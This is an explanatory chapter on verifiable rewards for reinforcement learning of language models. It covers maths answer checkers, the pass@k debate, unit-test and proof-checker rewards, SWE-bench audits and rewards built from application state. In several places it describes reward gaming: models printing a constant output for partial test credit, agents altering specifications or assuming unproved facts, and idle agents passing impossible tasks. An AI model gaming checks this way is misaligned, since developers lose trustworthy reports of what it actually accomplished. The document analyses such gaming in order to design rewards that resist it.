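DeepSeek's choice of rules suits problems with short answers. Graduate-level mathematics often asks for a matrix, an inequality or a formula, and one formula can take many forms. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, examined how well verifiers cope. Their rule-based example was math-verify, a widely used program that relies on a Python library for algebra. They give three cases in which it rejected an answer equal to the reference:

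- The two formulas for a probability density differed in the order of their terms and in where a constant stood.
- The reference was −4ni and the output −4in, with the i typed in a different font.
- The reference used the letter n in an infinite product where the output used m, and it also contained the words "The generating function is".

A language model can serve as the verifier. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer as input, and outputs whether the two answers are equivalent. Unlike a preference-trained reward model, the verifier is used for a question that has a definite answer.

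To compare the two approaches, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Only math-verify accepted half of them, and only o3 accepted the other half. Two people judged each answer, and the 168 on which they agreed became a test set called Principia VerifyBench. Precision in the table is the share of accepted answers that were equivalent to the reference, and recall is the share of equivalent answers that the verifier accepted.

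| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 6.0% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| general-verifier, trained for this task | 82.7% | 83.1% | 93.2% |
| CompassVerifier 7B, trained for this task | 88.7% | 93.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| o3 | 94.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 97.2% | 92.0% |

The test included only cases where math-verify and o3 disagreed, so math-verify's 6.0% is not its general accuracy. One of the two had to be wrong in each of the 168 cases, and o3 was right in 158 and math-verify in 10. The percentages also imply that math-verify wrongly rejected 70 answers and wrongly accepted 88, so strict rules are not always the cautious choice. How often each error occurs in ordinary use remains unknown because the team deliberately sampled equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement.

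The training comparison is more useful to a developer. The team used three verifiers to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on two datasets. DeepScaleR contains competition problems, most of which have numerical answers. The Principia Collection contains 248,748 synthetic problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Before this training, the model averaged 13.3 on benchmarks with several answer formats.

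| Training data | math-verify | general-verifier | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Principia Collection | 16.3 | 9.5 | 31.8 |

On the competition problems, the choice of verifier changed the result by less than two points. On the answers that are hard to check, whether training worked depended on the verifier. A poor verifier also lowered accuracy on answers that are easy to check. Accuracy on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number, was 12.5% before training on the Principia Collection. It rose to 22.7% with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, but fell to 5.5% with math-verify and 0.4% with general-verifier.

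General-verifier failed even though it agreed with people on 82.7% of a difficult test. One likely reason is its low precision, since about 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Training raises the probability of whatever the verifier accepts, and a fixed set of 168 answers can't measure how well a verifier performs once the policy has begun to favour the wrong answers it accepts.

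However, the comparison probably makes GPT-OSS-120B look better than it is. The same model had written the Principia problems, solved each of them eight times and judged which solutions matched. A solution became the reference answer if it had at least five matches. Rewards based on GPT-OSS-120B's equivalence judgments therefore fit this dataset unusually well. Those judgments were still sometimes inconsistent. The model could judge answer A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C, so the team had to add a procedure to repair such cases.

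A model also takes much more compute than a rule. With 256 problems per step and 32 outputs for each, the verifier has to check 8,192 outputs before every update. For problems with numerical answers, a gain of one or two points may not justify the extra compute.

Developers can avoid the difficulty by asking only questions with simple answers, but this has drawbacks. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to check, but a policy can often work backwards from the options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1 to 62.9 and Qwen3-235B's from 69.3 to 55.6. They also generated problems on the same topics in different formats and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each. The model averaged 25.2 after training on multiple choice, 31.2 after numerical answers and 31.8 after mathematical objects. Training on numerical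 answers, which a rule can check, therefore loses little compared with training on harder formats.

### Whether the training adds abilities

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% has two possible explanations. The policy may have learned to solve problems that were beyond the base model, or it may now solve on the first attempt what the base model solved once in many. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

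pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Suppose a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@100 are both 60%. The trained model's pass@1 is twelve times as high, but the base model has the higher pass rate from 18 attempts onward.

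In practice p is unknown. Researchers draw n outputs for each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 outputs are correct, the estimate for k = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to trained models from several developers and to their starting models. In mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the starting models caught up and usually passed them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k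 = 128. On AIME 2024, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before training. After training, it solved 19, all of which it had also solved before.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems the model can solve. They contrasted it with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions that a stronger model wrote. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored well above its base model at every k they tested.

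In an experiment of their own, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

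After 150 steps, the model's accuracy on new problems was two and a half times what it had been before training with one attempt, and less than a point lower with 256 attempts. Most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps were about 29 passes through the 2,000 training problems, whereas R1-Zero was trained on 1.6 passes through its data. In the last 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, so the model was probably memorising. The decline may therefore be due as much to repeating a small dataset as to RLVR.

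Changing the algorithm made little difference. After training with each of six methods, pass@1 on the test problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. At that stage, three of the six had a higher pass@256 than the base model, by less than a point. A small KL penalty, which one might expect to protect variety, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to make its outputs as varied as the base model's, recovered only part of the loss.

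In one sense, no amount of training adds anything new, because a language model already gives every possible output some probability, however small, and the ideal policy under a KL penalty only reweights these probabilities. Yue and colleagues admit that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so they limit the question to what a model can find in 128 to 1,024 attempts. Making that many attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct one. A person who wants a single answer gains more from a higher pass@1.

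A more damaging objection is that a correct answer does not prove that the model solved the problem. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning on the hardest problems. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, it had at least one sound solution to 24. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that are easy to guess, they found at least one sound solution from the base model for 5 of 6 such low-accuracy problems, and from the trained model for 4 of 6. These checks make pure guessing an unlikely explanation, but they cover very few difficult problems.

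Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this objection systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an output only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on answer checks, and used an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge each output's reasoning several times. On ordinary pass@k, they found the same crossing as Yue and colleagues. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear for 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data was collected.

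They also offer an explanation of why a reward that ignores reasoning can improve it. Suppose a share q of the outputs reason correctly, correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a, and flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability b. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − q)(a − b)/σ

flawed reasoning: −q(a − b)/σ

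Suppose a fraction q = 0.3 of solutions use sound reasoning, and sound and flawed reasoning reach the right answer with probabilities a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The mean reward is then 0.41 and its standard deviation σ is 0.49, so sound reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.00 and flawed reasoning −0.43. Training favours sound reasoning as long as a is greater than b, which is plausible but not guaranteed. A flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer gets +1.20, the same as a sound solution that reaches it. This argument applies only to the problems used in training, and it is not evidence that the base model lacked the sound solutions.

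When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, sound reasoning became more common on unseen AIME problems within the first 20 steps. But after 180 steps, when the policy answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, a substantial share of those correct answers still used flawed reasoning. A 0/1 answer check gives flawed and sound solutions the same reward if they reach the right number, so it provides no signal for repairing the flawed ones.

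Wen and colleagues' main result depends on the judge. They checked some of its verdicts by hand and obtained similar results whether they required one, most or all of its verdicts to be favourable. But they count reasoning as correct only if it is complete, so a judge could reject a base model's solution that had the right idea but skipped steps. The trained model's advantage was also small on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva, which has many physics questions and free-form answers, while the model had trained on mathematics with whole-number answers. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Wen and colleagues write more confidently that RLVR can extend the boundary of a model's reasoning in both mathematics and programming.

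Other replies concern the training itself. The ProRL paper (2025), which introduced a method of prolonged training, reports new patterns of reasoning after RLVR. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped before real exploration could begin, but acknowledged a loss on pass@k. Longer training made the loss worse in Yue and colleagues' experiment, but they used a single small set of problems, so the experiment doesn't test whether longer training helps when the problems are varied. Wen and colleagues also cite the team behind AceReason-Nemotron, another model trained on mathematics and code, which found statistically significant gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024. Its lead over the base model persisted on a recent programming test, where guessing rarely works.

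*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues against Yue and colleagues. The evidence so far suggests that short training on one kind of problem mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. The case that training can do more rests on longer and more varied training, and on tests that a base model cannot pass by luck.

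## Running the output: unit tests, compilers and proof checkers

Two correct programs for the same task may share almost no lines. As Le, Wang and colleagues note in *CodeRL* (2022), comparing a generated program with a stored solution is therefore a poor test of whether the generated program works. A verifier for code instead runs the program and checks what it does.

### From code to a score

The French developer Mistral describes a typical verifier in *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model. Apart from small adjustments for length and language, the score comes from five steps:

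1. The verifier checks the format. An output without a marked reasoning part and a code block gets 0 and goes no further. The others get 0.1.
2. It copies the first code block and, if the code is in C++, compiles it within 10 seconds.
3. It draws 20 unit tests at random from those stored for the problem. Each test consists of an input and the expected output.
4. It runs the program on every test, with a limit of 4 seconds and 300 megabytes of memory per test.
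5. If the program passes all 20 tests, the verifier adds 0.9, for a total of 1.0.

All outputs in a group face the same 20 tests. Otherwise one program could beat another just by drawing easier tests.

Generated code may delete files or loop forever, so developers run it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, use a sandbox called firejail. They allow each program three times the running time of a reference solution, but never less than 10 or more than 30 seconds. A correct but very slow program therefore fails, so the reward depends partly on speed.

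Speed can be the main reward. In an experiment in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy rewrites a C++ program to make it faster. The reward is 0 if any test fails, and otherwise the original program's running time divided by the new one's. A rewrite that takes half the time earns 2, and an unchanged copy earns 1. The verifier counts clock ticks on a simulated processor, because real running times vary with whatever else the machine is doing.

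The stored tests need checking too. Mistral ran known solutions on each test and discarded the test if their outputs disagreed too much. If the solutions agreed with each other but not with the stored output, Mistral replaced that output with their most common result.

### CodeRL's four levels

Some early systems rewarded code for compiling, which an empty program can also do. CodeRL went one step further, according to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023), by rewarding programs that passed unit tests. Its reward has four levels:

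| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It crashes while running | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

Le and colleagues use the same self-critical baseline that Rennie and colleagues used for captions, subtracting the reward of the model's most probable program from the reward of each sampled program. If the most probable program crashes (−0.6) and a sampled one merely fails a test (−0.3), the sampled program's advantage is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3. The update then makes the sampled program more likely, even though it is wrong.

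A single misplaced space can break a Python program, so weighting every token equally in the update is crude. Le and colleagues trained a critic to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. They then weighted each token by the probability that the critic assigned to the actual outcome at that token.

CodeRL trained CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems with about 21 tests each. The trained model's pass@1 was 2.69%, compared with 1.82% for GPT-J, a model almost eight times as large that was trained only to imitate solutions. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the figures were 20.98% and 17.63%. CodeRL also used example tests and a critic to revise programs during generation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

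### Partial credit for some of the tests

CodeRL gives the same reward, −0.3, to a program that fails one test and to a program that fails all of them. A 0/1 reward doesn't distinguish them either, and on hard problems it often gives every program in a GRPO group a zero. The obvious fix is to reward the fraction of tests passed.

The fraction of tests passed can be a misleading reward. Suppose the task is to determine whether a route exists between two cities, and the expected answer is "no" in three of the ten tests. A program that prints "no" without reading its input gets a reward of 0.3. If the other three programs in its group pass no tests, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct program in a group of four would get.

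Developers have tried several compromises. *MA-RLHF* (2024) keeps CodeRL's penalties for crashes and compilation errors, but if a program runs, its reward is −0.3 plus 1.3 times the fraction of tests passed. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the fraction of tests passed before the first failure. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus of 2 for passing every test. The table applies each rule to ten tests, assuming that any failures come last.

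| Scoring rule | Prints a constant, passes 3 | Nearly right, passes 9 | Right, passes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction passed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| −0.3 + 1.3 × fraction | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Squared fraction | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Fraction plus bonus | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |

*Agnostics* (2025) tested a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong output. Models trained with this reward often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a constant, such as "0". They scored below the comparison model on two sets of test problems.

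Li and colleagues directly compared the fractional reward with the all-or-nothing reward. They trained three models on 3,521 problems, with 16 outputs per problem and no KL penalty, and tested them on 403 others. They also trained one of the models with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all or nothing | pass@1, fraction | pass@16, all or nothing | pass@16, fraction |
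|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed sped up early training in the first of these runs, but it never produced a clearly better model, and with 16 attempts the result was about two points worse every time. It did not help to give harder tests more weight or to switch to all-or-nothing scoring after a third of the training. Similarly, Mistral discarded only a third as much data when it rewarded the fraction, but its model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems.

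The fraction of tests passed did supply more information, since 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained three or more distinct values. Li and colleagues argue that this information is too often misleading. A brute-force program can pass most tests without being close to a full solution, while a program with the right approach and one small bug may fail nearly all of them. When no output in a group is fully correct, the partly correct ones also push the policy in different directions, and their effects tend to cancel out. These results come from models with at most about 7 billion parameters, trained with algorithms that don't use a critic.

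### Training on real repositories

Contest problems require one self-contained program, but most software work changes an existing repository, the collection of files that makes up a project. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, made such changes into tasks that a program can grade. Each task is built from an issue (a bug report or request) on the code-hosting site GitHub and the change that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the old code. The grader applies the model's patch and runs hidden tests, some of which failed before the original fix and should now pass, and others of which passed before and should still pass.

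The same construction supplies training data. *SWE-MILE* (2026) traces the growth of this data across three projects. SWE-Gym built runnable environments from real issues, SWE-smith produced tens of thousands of tasks by inserting artificial bugs into real code, and SWE-Universe then reached roughly a million tasks. Training on such tasks takes a lot of computing power. Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 environments at once, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

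Most of these systems use a simple reward. In *VerlTool* (2025), an agent (a model that acts over many steps, here by typing commands) earns 1 if it finishes normally and all tests pass, and 0 otherwise. Each command is limited to 90 seconds and each attempt to 20 minutes. Attempts that run out of time score 0, but the training program leaves them out of the gradient so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid actions just because the machine was slow.

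*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training recipe with a graded reward. Its dataset, SWE-Proof, has 500 issues built on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench screened by human experts. The reward for a patch is the fraction of failing tests it fixes, minus the fraction of passing tests it breaks, plus a bonus for fixing all and breaking none. A patch that fixes three of four failing tests but breaks 5 of 50 passing tests scores 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. The agent must also submit a small program with a machine-checked proof of the behaviour that the fix requires.

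GRPO training started from a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that had already practised writing such proofs. The share of held-out issues the model resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, while the share of training issues rose much further, from 52.7% to 82.4%. The 72.5% is the best value reached during training, so it is somewhat optimistic. In a run without a second model to help with the proofs, the rate went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no statistically clear trend.

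### When the tests are wrong

Developers don't write a repository's tests to grade outsiders' patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. That comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound.

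In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that were not in the issue. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality beyond what the issue described. One task describes a single bug in a function for modular roots, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

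OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review led by AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. The engineers judged that the tests in 9.4% of the tasks checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass.

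Both benchmarks are for evaluating models, and the audits do not measure the quality of any training set. But the tests in training sets are unlikely to be much better, because they come from the same kind of source and engineers cannot review a million tasks by hand. Ma and colleagues trained directly on issues from SWE-bench Verified and graded patches with its tests.

An overly strict test harms training in the same way as an answer checker that rejects 50% when the reference answer is 1/2. If one patch in the group happens to use the function name the test expects, GRPO pushes the policy away from correct patches that use other names. A lenient test rewards incomplete work, and a policy may learn to exploit such gaps. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed reduces some of these errors, but it does not help when a patch lacks the expected function name, because every test in the file then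 fails.

### What a proof checker checks

Formal verification covers all inputs, including those that even a sound test suite misses. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must guarantee, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it.

Dafny is a programming language with such a verifier built in. Ma and colleagues give the example of a method that searches an array for a value x and returns a position i. Its specification has three postconditions, which must hold when the method ends:

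- i lies between 0 and the length of the array.
- If i is less than the length, the element at position i equals x.
- No element before position i equals x.

Returning the length therefore means that x does not occur. Dafny breaks the claim that the code satisfies the specification into smaller logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automatic solver. For loops, the programmer usually has to supply an invariant, a fact that holds before and after every pass, such as "no element checked so far equals x". Finding these invariants is often harder than writing the code.

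Lean is a proof assistant, used mainly for mathematics. A user builds a proof with commands called tactics, each of which transforms what remains to be proved. The tactics produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step is valid. The result of this check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so a policy can search for proofs by guessing.

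Neither tool can check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Without the third postcondition in the search example, a method that always returns the length of the array is provably correct, even though it reports that x does not occur whatever the array contains. When a model also writes the specification, the reward must be designed to guard against statements with no content. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write specifications along with tests for them, ignores any test that doesn't refer to the model's own definitions, since a test such as "check that true is true" always passes.

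### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to prove mathematical statements, using a proof checker's verdict as the reward. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof needs. A tree search uses these tactics and estimates to explore possible proofs in Lean.

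AlphaProof gives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits into parts that need 3 and 7 further tactics, the score counts only the longer branch, −7 instead of −10, which favours splits into parts of similar difficulty. AlphaProof discards failed attempts and trains the network to predict the tactics in successful ones, rather than using the policy gradient.

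People have formalised far too few problems for this kind of training. The team therefore trained a language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative versions of the same problem. The model correctly translated only 60% of 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). These errors mattered little for training because AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated statement by trying to prove or disprove it. The program that assigned problems favoured statements that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, much as GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results.

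A mistranslation does matter when the aim is to solve a particular problem, so experts translated the five non-geometry problems of the 2024 IMO by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, including the competition's hardest, after two to three days of extra training for each problem on variants of it. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. On a larger set of past IMO problems, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of computation per problem on one Google TPU chip, and 58.3% with the equivalent of 500 days per problem. A separate run of Lean also checked every proof and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms.

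Later provers have done better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and another, Aristotle, that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO.

### From error messages to a graded reward

A verifier's verdict is all or nothing as well. Ma and colleagues' main experiments replace it with a graded score based on the error messages, which list the obligations that Dafny could not prove. Before an attempt begins, their program counts the obligations of each kind that the task requires. The score, Ω, is the weighted average, over the kinds, of the fraction proved. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1 and preconditions (conditions that must hold when the code calls another method) a weight of 0.5. If a program proves two of three postconditions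 and all its preconditions, then

Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.78

Because the counts are fixed in advance, the policy can't raise Ω by adding trivial obligations of its own. It could still change the specification or tell Dafny to assume the missing fact. An integrity audit therefore compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for assumptions that the verifier would accept without proof. The full score is

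s = Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof assumes what it should prove) + 2 (if everything verifies and the audit finds nothing)

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or less |

The agent has up to 20 turns to submit programs, read the messages and revise. A second model, trained only to write annotations and then frozen, writes its own proof for each submission, and the higher score counts.

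On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of programs that people wrote and verified, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced verified code for 66.1% before training and 93.5% after it. Without the second model it reached 88.7%. An otherwise identical run with a reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 otherwise reached only 71.0%. Imitating reference solutions lowered the rate to 53.2%. When the code was already there and only the annotations were missing, the graded reward made little difference: it reached 76.7%, and the 0/1 reward reached 75.2%. Smaller models gained 8 to 13 points on the full task. For every method, the team reported the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, so all the trained figures are probably a little high.

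This looks like the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for tests, and the reason is not clear. Counting obligations can still reward a worthless program. In the search example, a method that always returns 0 satisfies two of the three postconditions. One difference is the bonus, which puts every complete proof at least a full point above any partial one, whereas passing nine tests out of ten scores almost as high as passing all ten. The agent can also act on the error messages within the same attempt. Neither team tested these explanations.

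The repository experiment shows how much can depend on which statement is proved. Its proofs were about a small model of the behaviour that the issue required, not the repository's own code. Before training, 76.1% of the proofs verified but only 59.6% of the patches passed the tests. So for at least 16.5% of the issues, the agent had a valid proof and a patch that failed, though some of those failures may be due to faulty tests.

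## Scoring the final state of an application

An agent working in an application may cancel an order, move a file or send a message, and its closing reply may describe these actions wrongly. A reward function can avoid relying on the reply by inspecting the application's data after the agent has stopped.

### The difference between two states

The application state is all the data that a program holds at a given moment, such as database rows, files and settings. Let s₀ be the state before the agent acts and s₁ the state afterwards. The difference Δ(s₀, s₁) lists every row that the agent added, deleted or altered, with its old and new values. Each task has its own function f, which turns this list into a number:

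r = f( Δ(s₀, s₁) )

The agent may get from s₀ to s₁ by calling tools, which are functions such as "cancel order", or by tapping on a screen. The formula doesn't include the steps it takes. All rollouts in a GRPO group have to start from the same s₀, so the training program gives each one a fresh copy of the data.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to cancel and refund order 1042, which cost 60 euros. The database has one row per order, with a price, a status and the amount refunded.

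```
function reward(before, after):
    old = before.orders[1042]
    new = after.orders[1042]
    cancelled    = (new.status == "cancelled")
    refunded     = (new.refund == old.price)
    nothing_else = (no row except orders[1042] differs)
    if cancelled and refunded and nothing_else: return 1
    else: return 0
```

The function takes the price from the state before the run. If it used the price after the run, an agent with permission to edit orders could set the price to 0, refund nothing and still pass.

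| Run | Order cancelled | Refund equals price | No other row changed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels order 1042 and refunds 60 euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Does the same, but also cancels order 1043 | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Does nothing | No | No | Yes | 0 |

The idle run meets one of the three conditions by doing nothing. If the developer gives a third of a point for each condition, the careless run would earn 0.67 and the idle run 0.33. In a group of only these two runs, GRPO would give the careless run an advantage of +1 and the idle run −1, so training would make the agent more likely to cancel a stranger's order.

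A check that nothing else changed has to ignore routine changes, such as the log entries or timestamp updates that many applications make at every step. Some tasks also have several correct endings. If the shop allows refunds either to the card or as store credit, a function that accepts only one of them rejects good work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for tests of this kind, which calls for a stored solution that covers every state a successful agent can reach and a check that examines irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones.

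### When the right outcome is no change

Now suppose order 1042 has already shipped, and the shop's rules forbid cancelling shipped orders. The agent should look up the order, apply the rule and decline. The correct final state is the initial state, so the reward function returns 1 if Δ is empty. It also returns 1 for an agent that crashes at the start or never opens the order.

Zhu and colleagues found this flaw in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. On the shop tasks, the empty-response agent passed 6%, presumably because fewer of them should end with the data unchanged.

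The audit concerned evaluation, but the function would give the same scores if it were used as a reward. If some runs in a group wrongly cancel the shipped order, GRPO reinforces a run that gave up at once as much as one that read the rules and declined. The solution is to require something an idle agent can't produce, such as a reply that gives the shipping date as the reason for refusing.

Leaving out tasks that call for a refusal has its own drawback. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) left such tasks out of Agent World Model, a system that generates practice applications for agents. They tested the trained models on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark with a hallucination category. In that category, the score of their 8-billion-parameter model fell from 76.4 to 70.8, although the scores of their smaller and larger models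 hardly changed. They suspect the drop came from a part of their reward that always encourages tool use and penalises refusals.

Partial credit can also reward inaction, even when the task requires a change. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, illustrate their reward with the task of ordering a beef burger without onions:

r = α · [the cart contains a burger] + (1 − α) · [the cart contains no onion]

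Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, a burger with onions earns 0.5, as Cao and colleagues intend, but an empty cart also earns 0.5. Multiplying the second term by the first bracket would fix this, because the absence of onions would then earn reward only when there is a burger.

### Rebuilding apps so that a program can read their data

Consumer apps keep most of their data on the companies' servers, where a training program can't read or reset it. Developers have often used a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to judge success from screenshots instead. Two recent systems avoid the need for this by using imitations of the apps.

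*PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 34 imitation Android apps modelled on screenshots and recordings of real use. Each app stores the user's data in a single-file SQLite database, and a reset restores the original copy. One task is to search for "Project Group" in an imitation of the messaging app QQ and mark it as a favourite. The verifier queries the table of favourites and returns 1 if a row has type "group" and target number 4. When the task is a question, the verifier checks the reply for a value stored in the app. Of the 120 tasks in PhoneWorld's own benchmark, the verifier scores 71 with a database query and 49 by checking an answer.

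The QQ rule is less strict than the one in the order example. It checks only whether the required row exists, so an agent that also marks ten other groups as favourites still passes.

GUI-Genesis builds a small web application for each task, based on screenshots of mini-apps in the Chinese app WeChat. Its reward function reads the application's internal variables and can give partial credit. To test whether this helps, Cao and colleagues trained the same agent, based on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, in three ways. People then judged each version's attempts at 149 new tasks in the live apps. The number of tasks solved can be calculated from the published percentages.

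| Training | Success in live apps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 36.9% | 55 |
| Live apps, model judging screenshots | 40.9% | 61 |
| Rebuilt apps, model judging screenshots | 41.6% | 62 |
| Rebuilt apps, code reading the state | 42.3% | 63 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the code reward's lead to its precision, but it beat the screenshot judge by only one task when both were used in the same apps. There is stronger evidence that training in imitation apps worked about as well as training in the live ones. An action took 0.42 seconds in the imitations and 4.81 in the live apps, and the team estimates that one pass through 1,000 live environments would cost over $28,000 more in device rental and judging fees.

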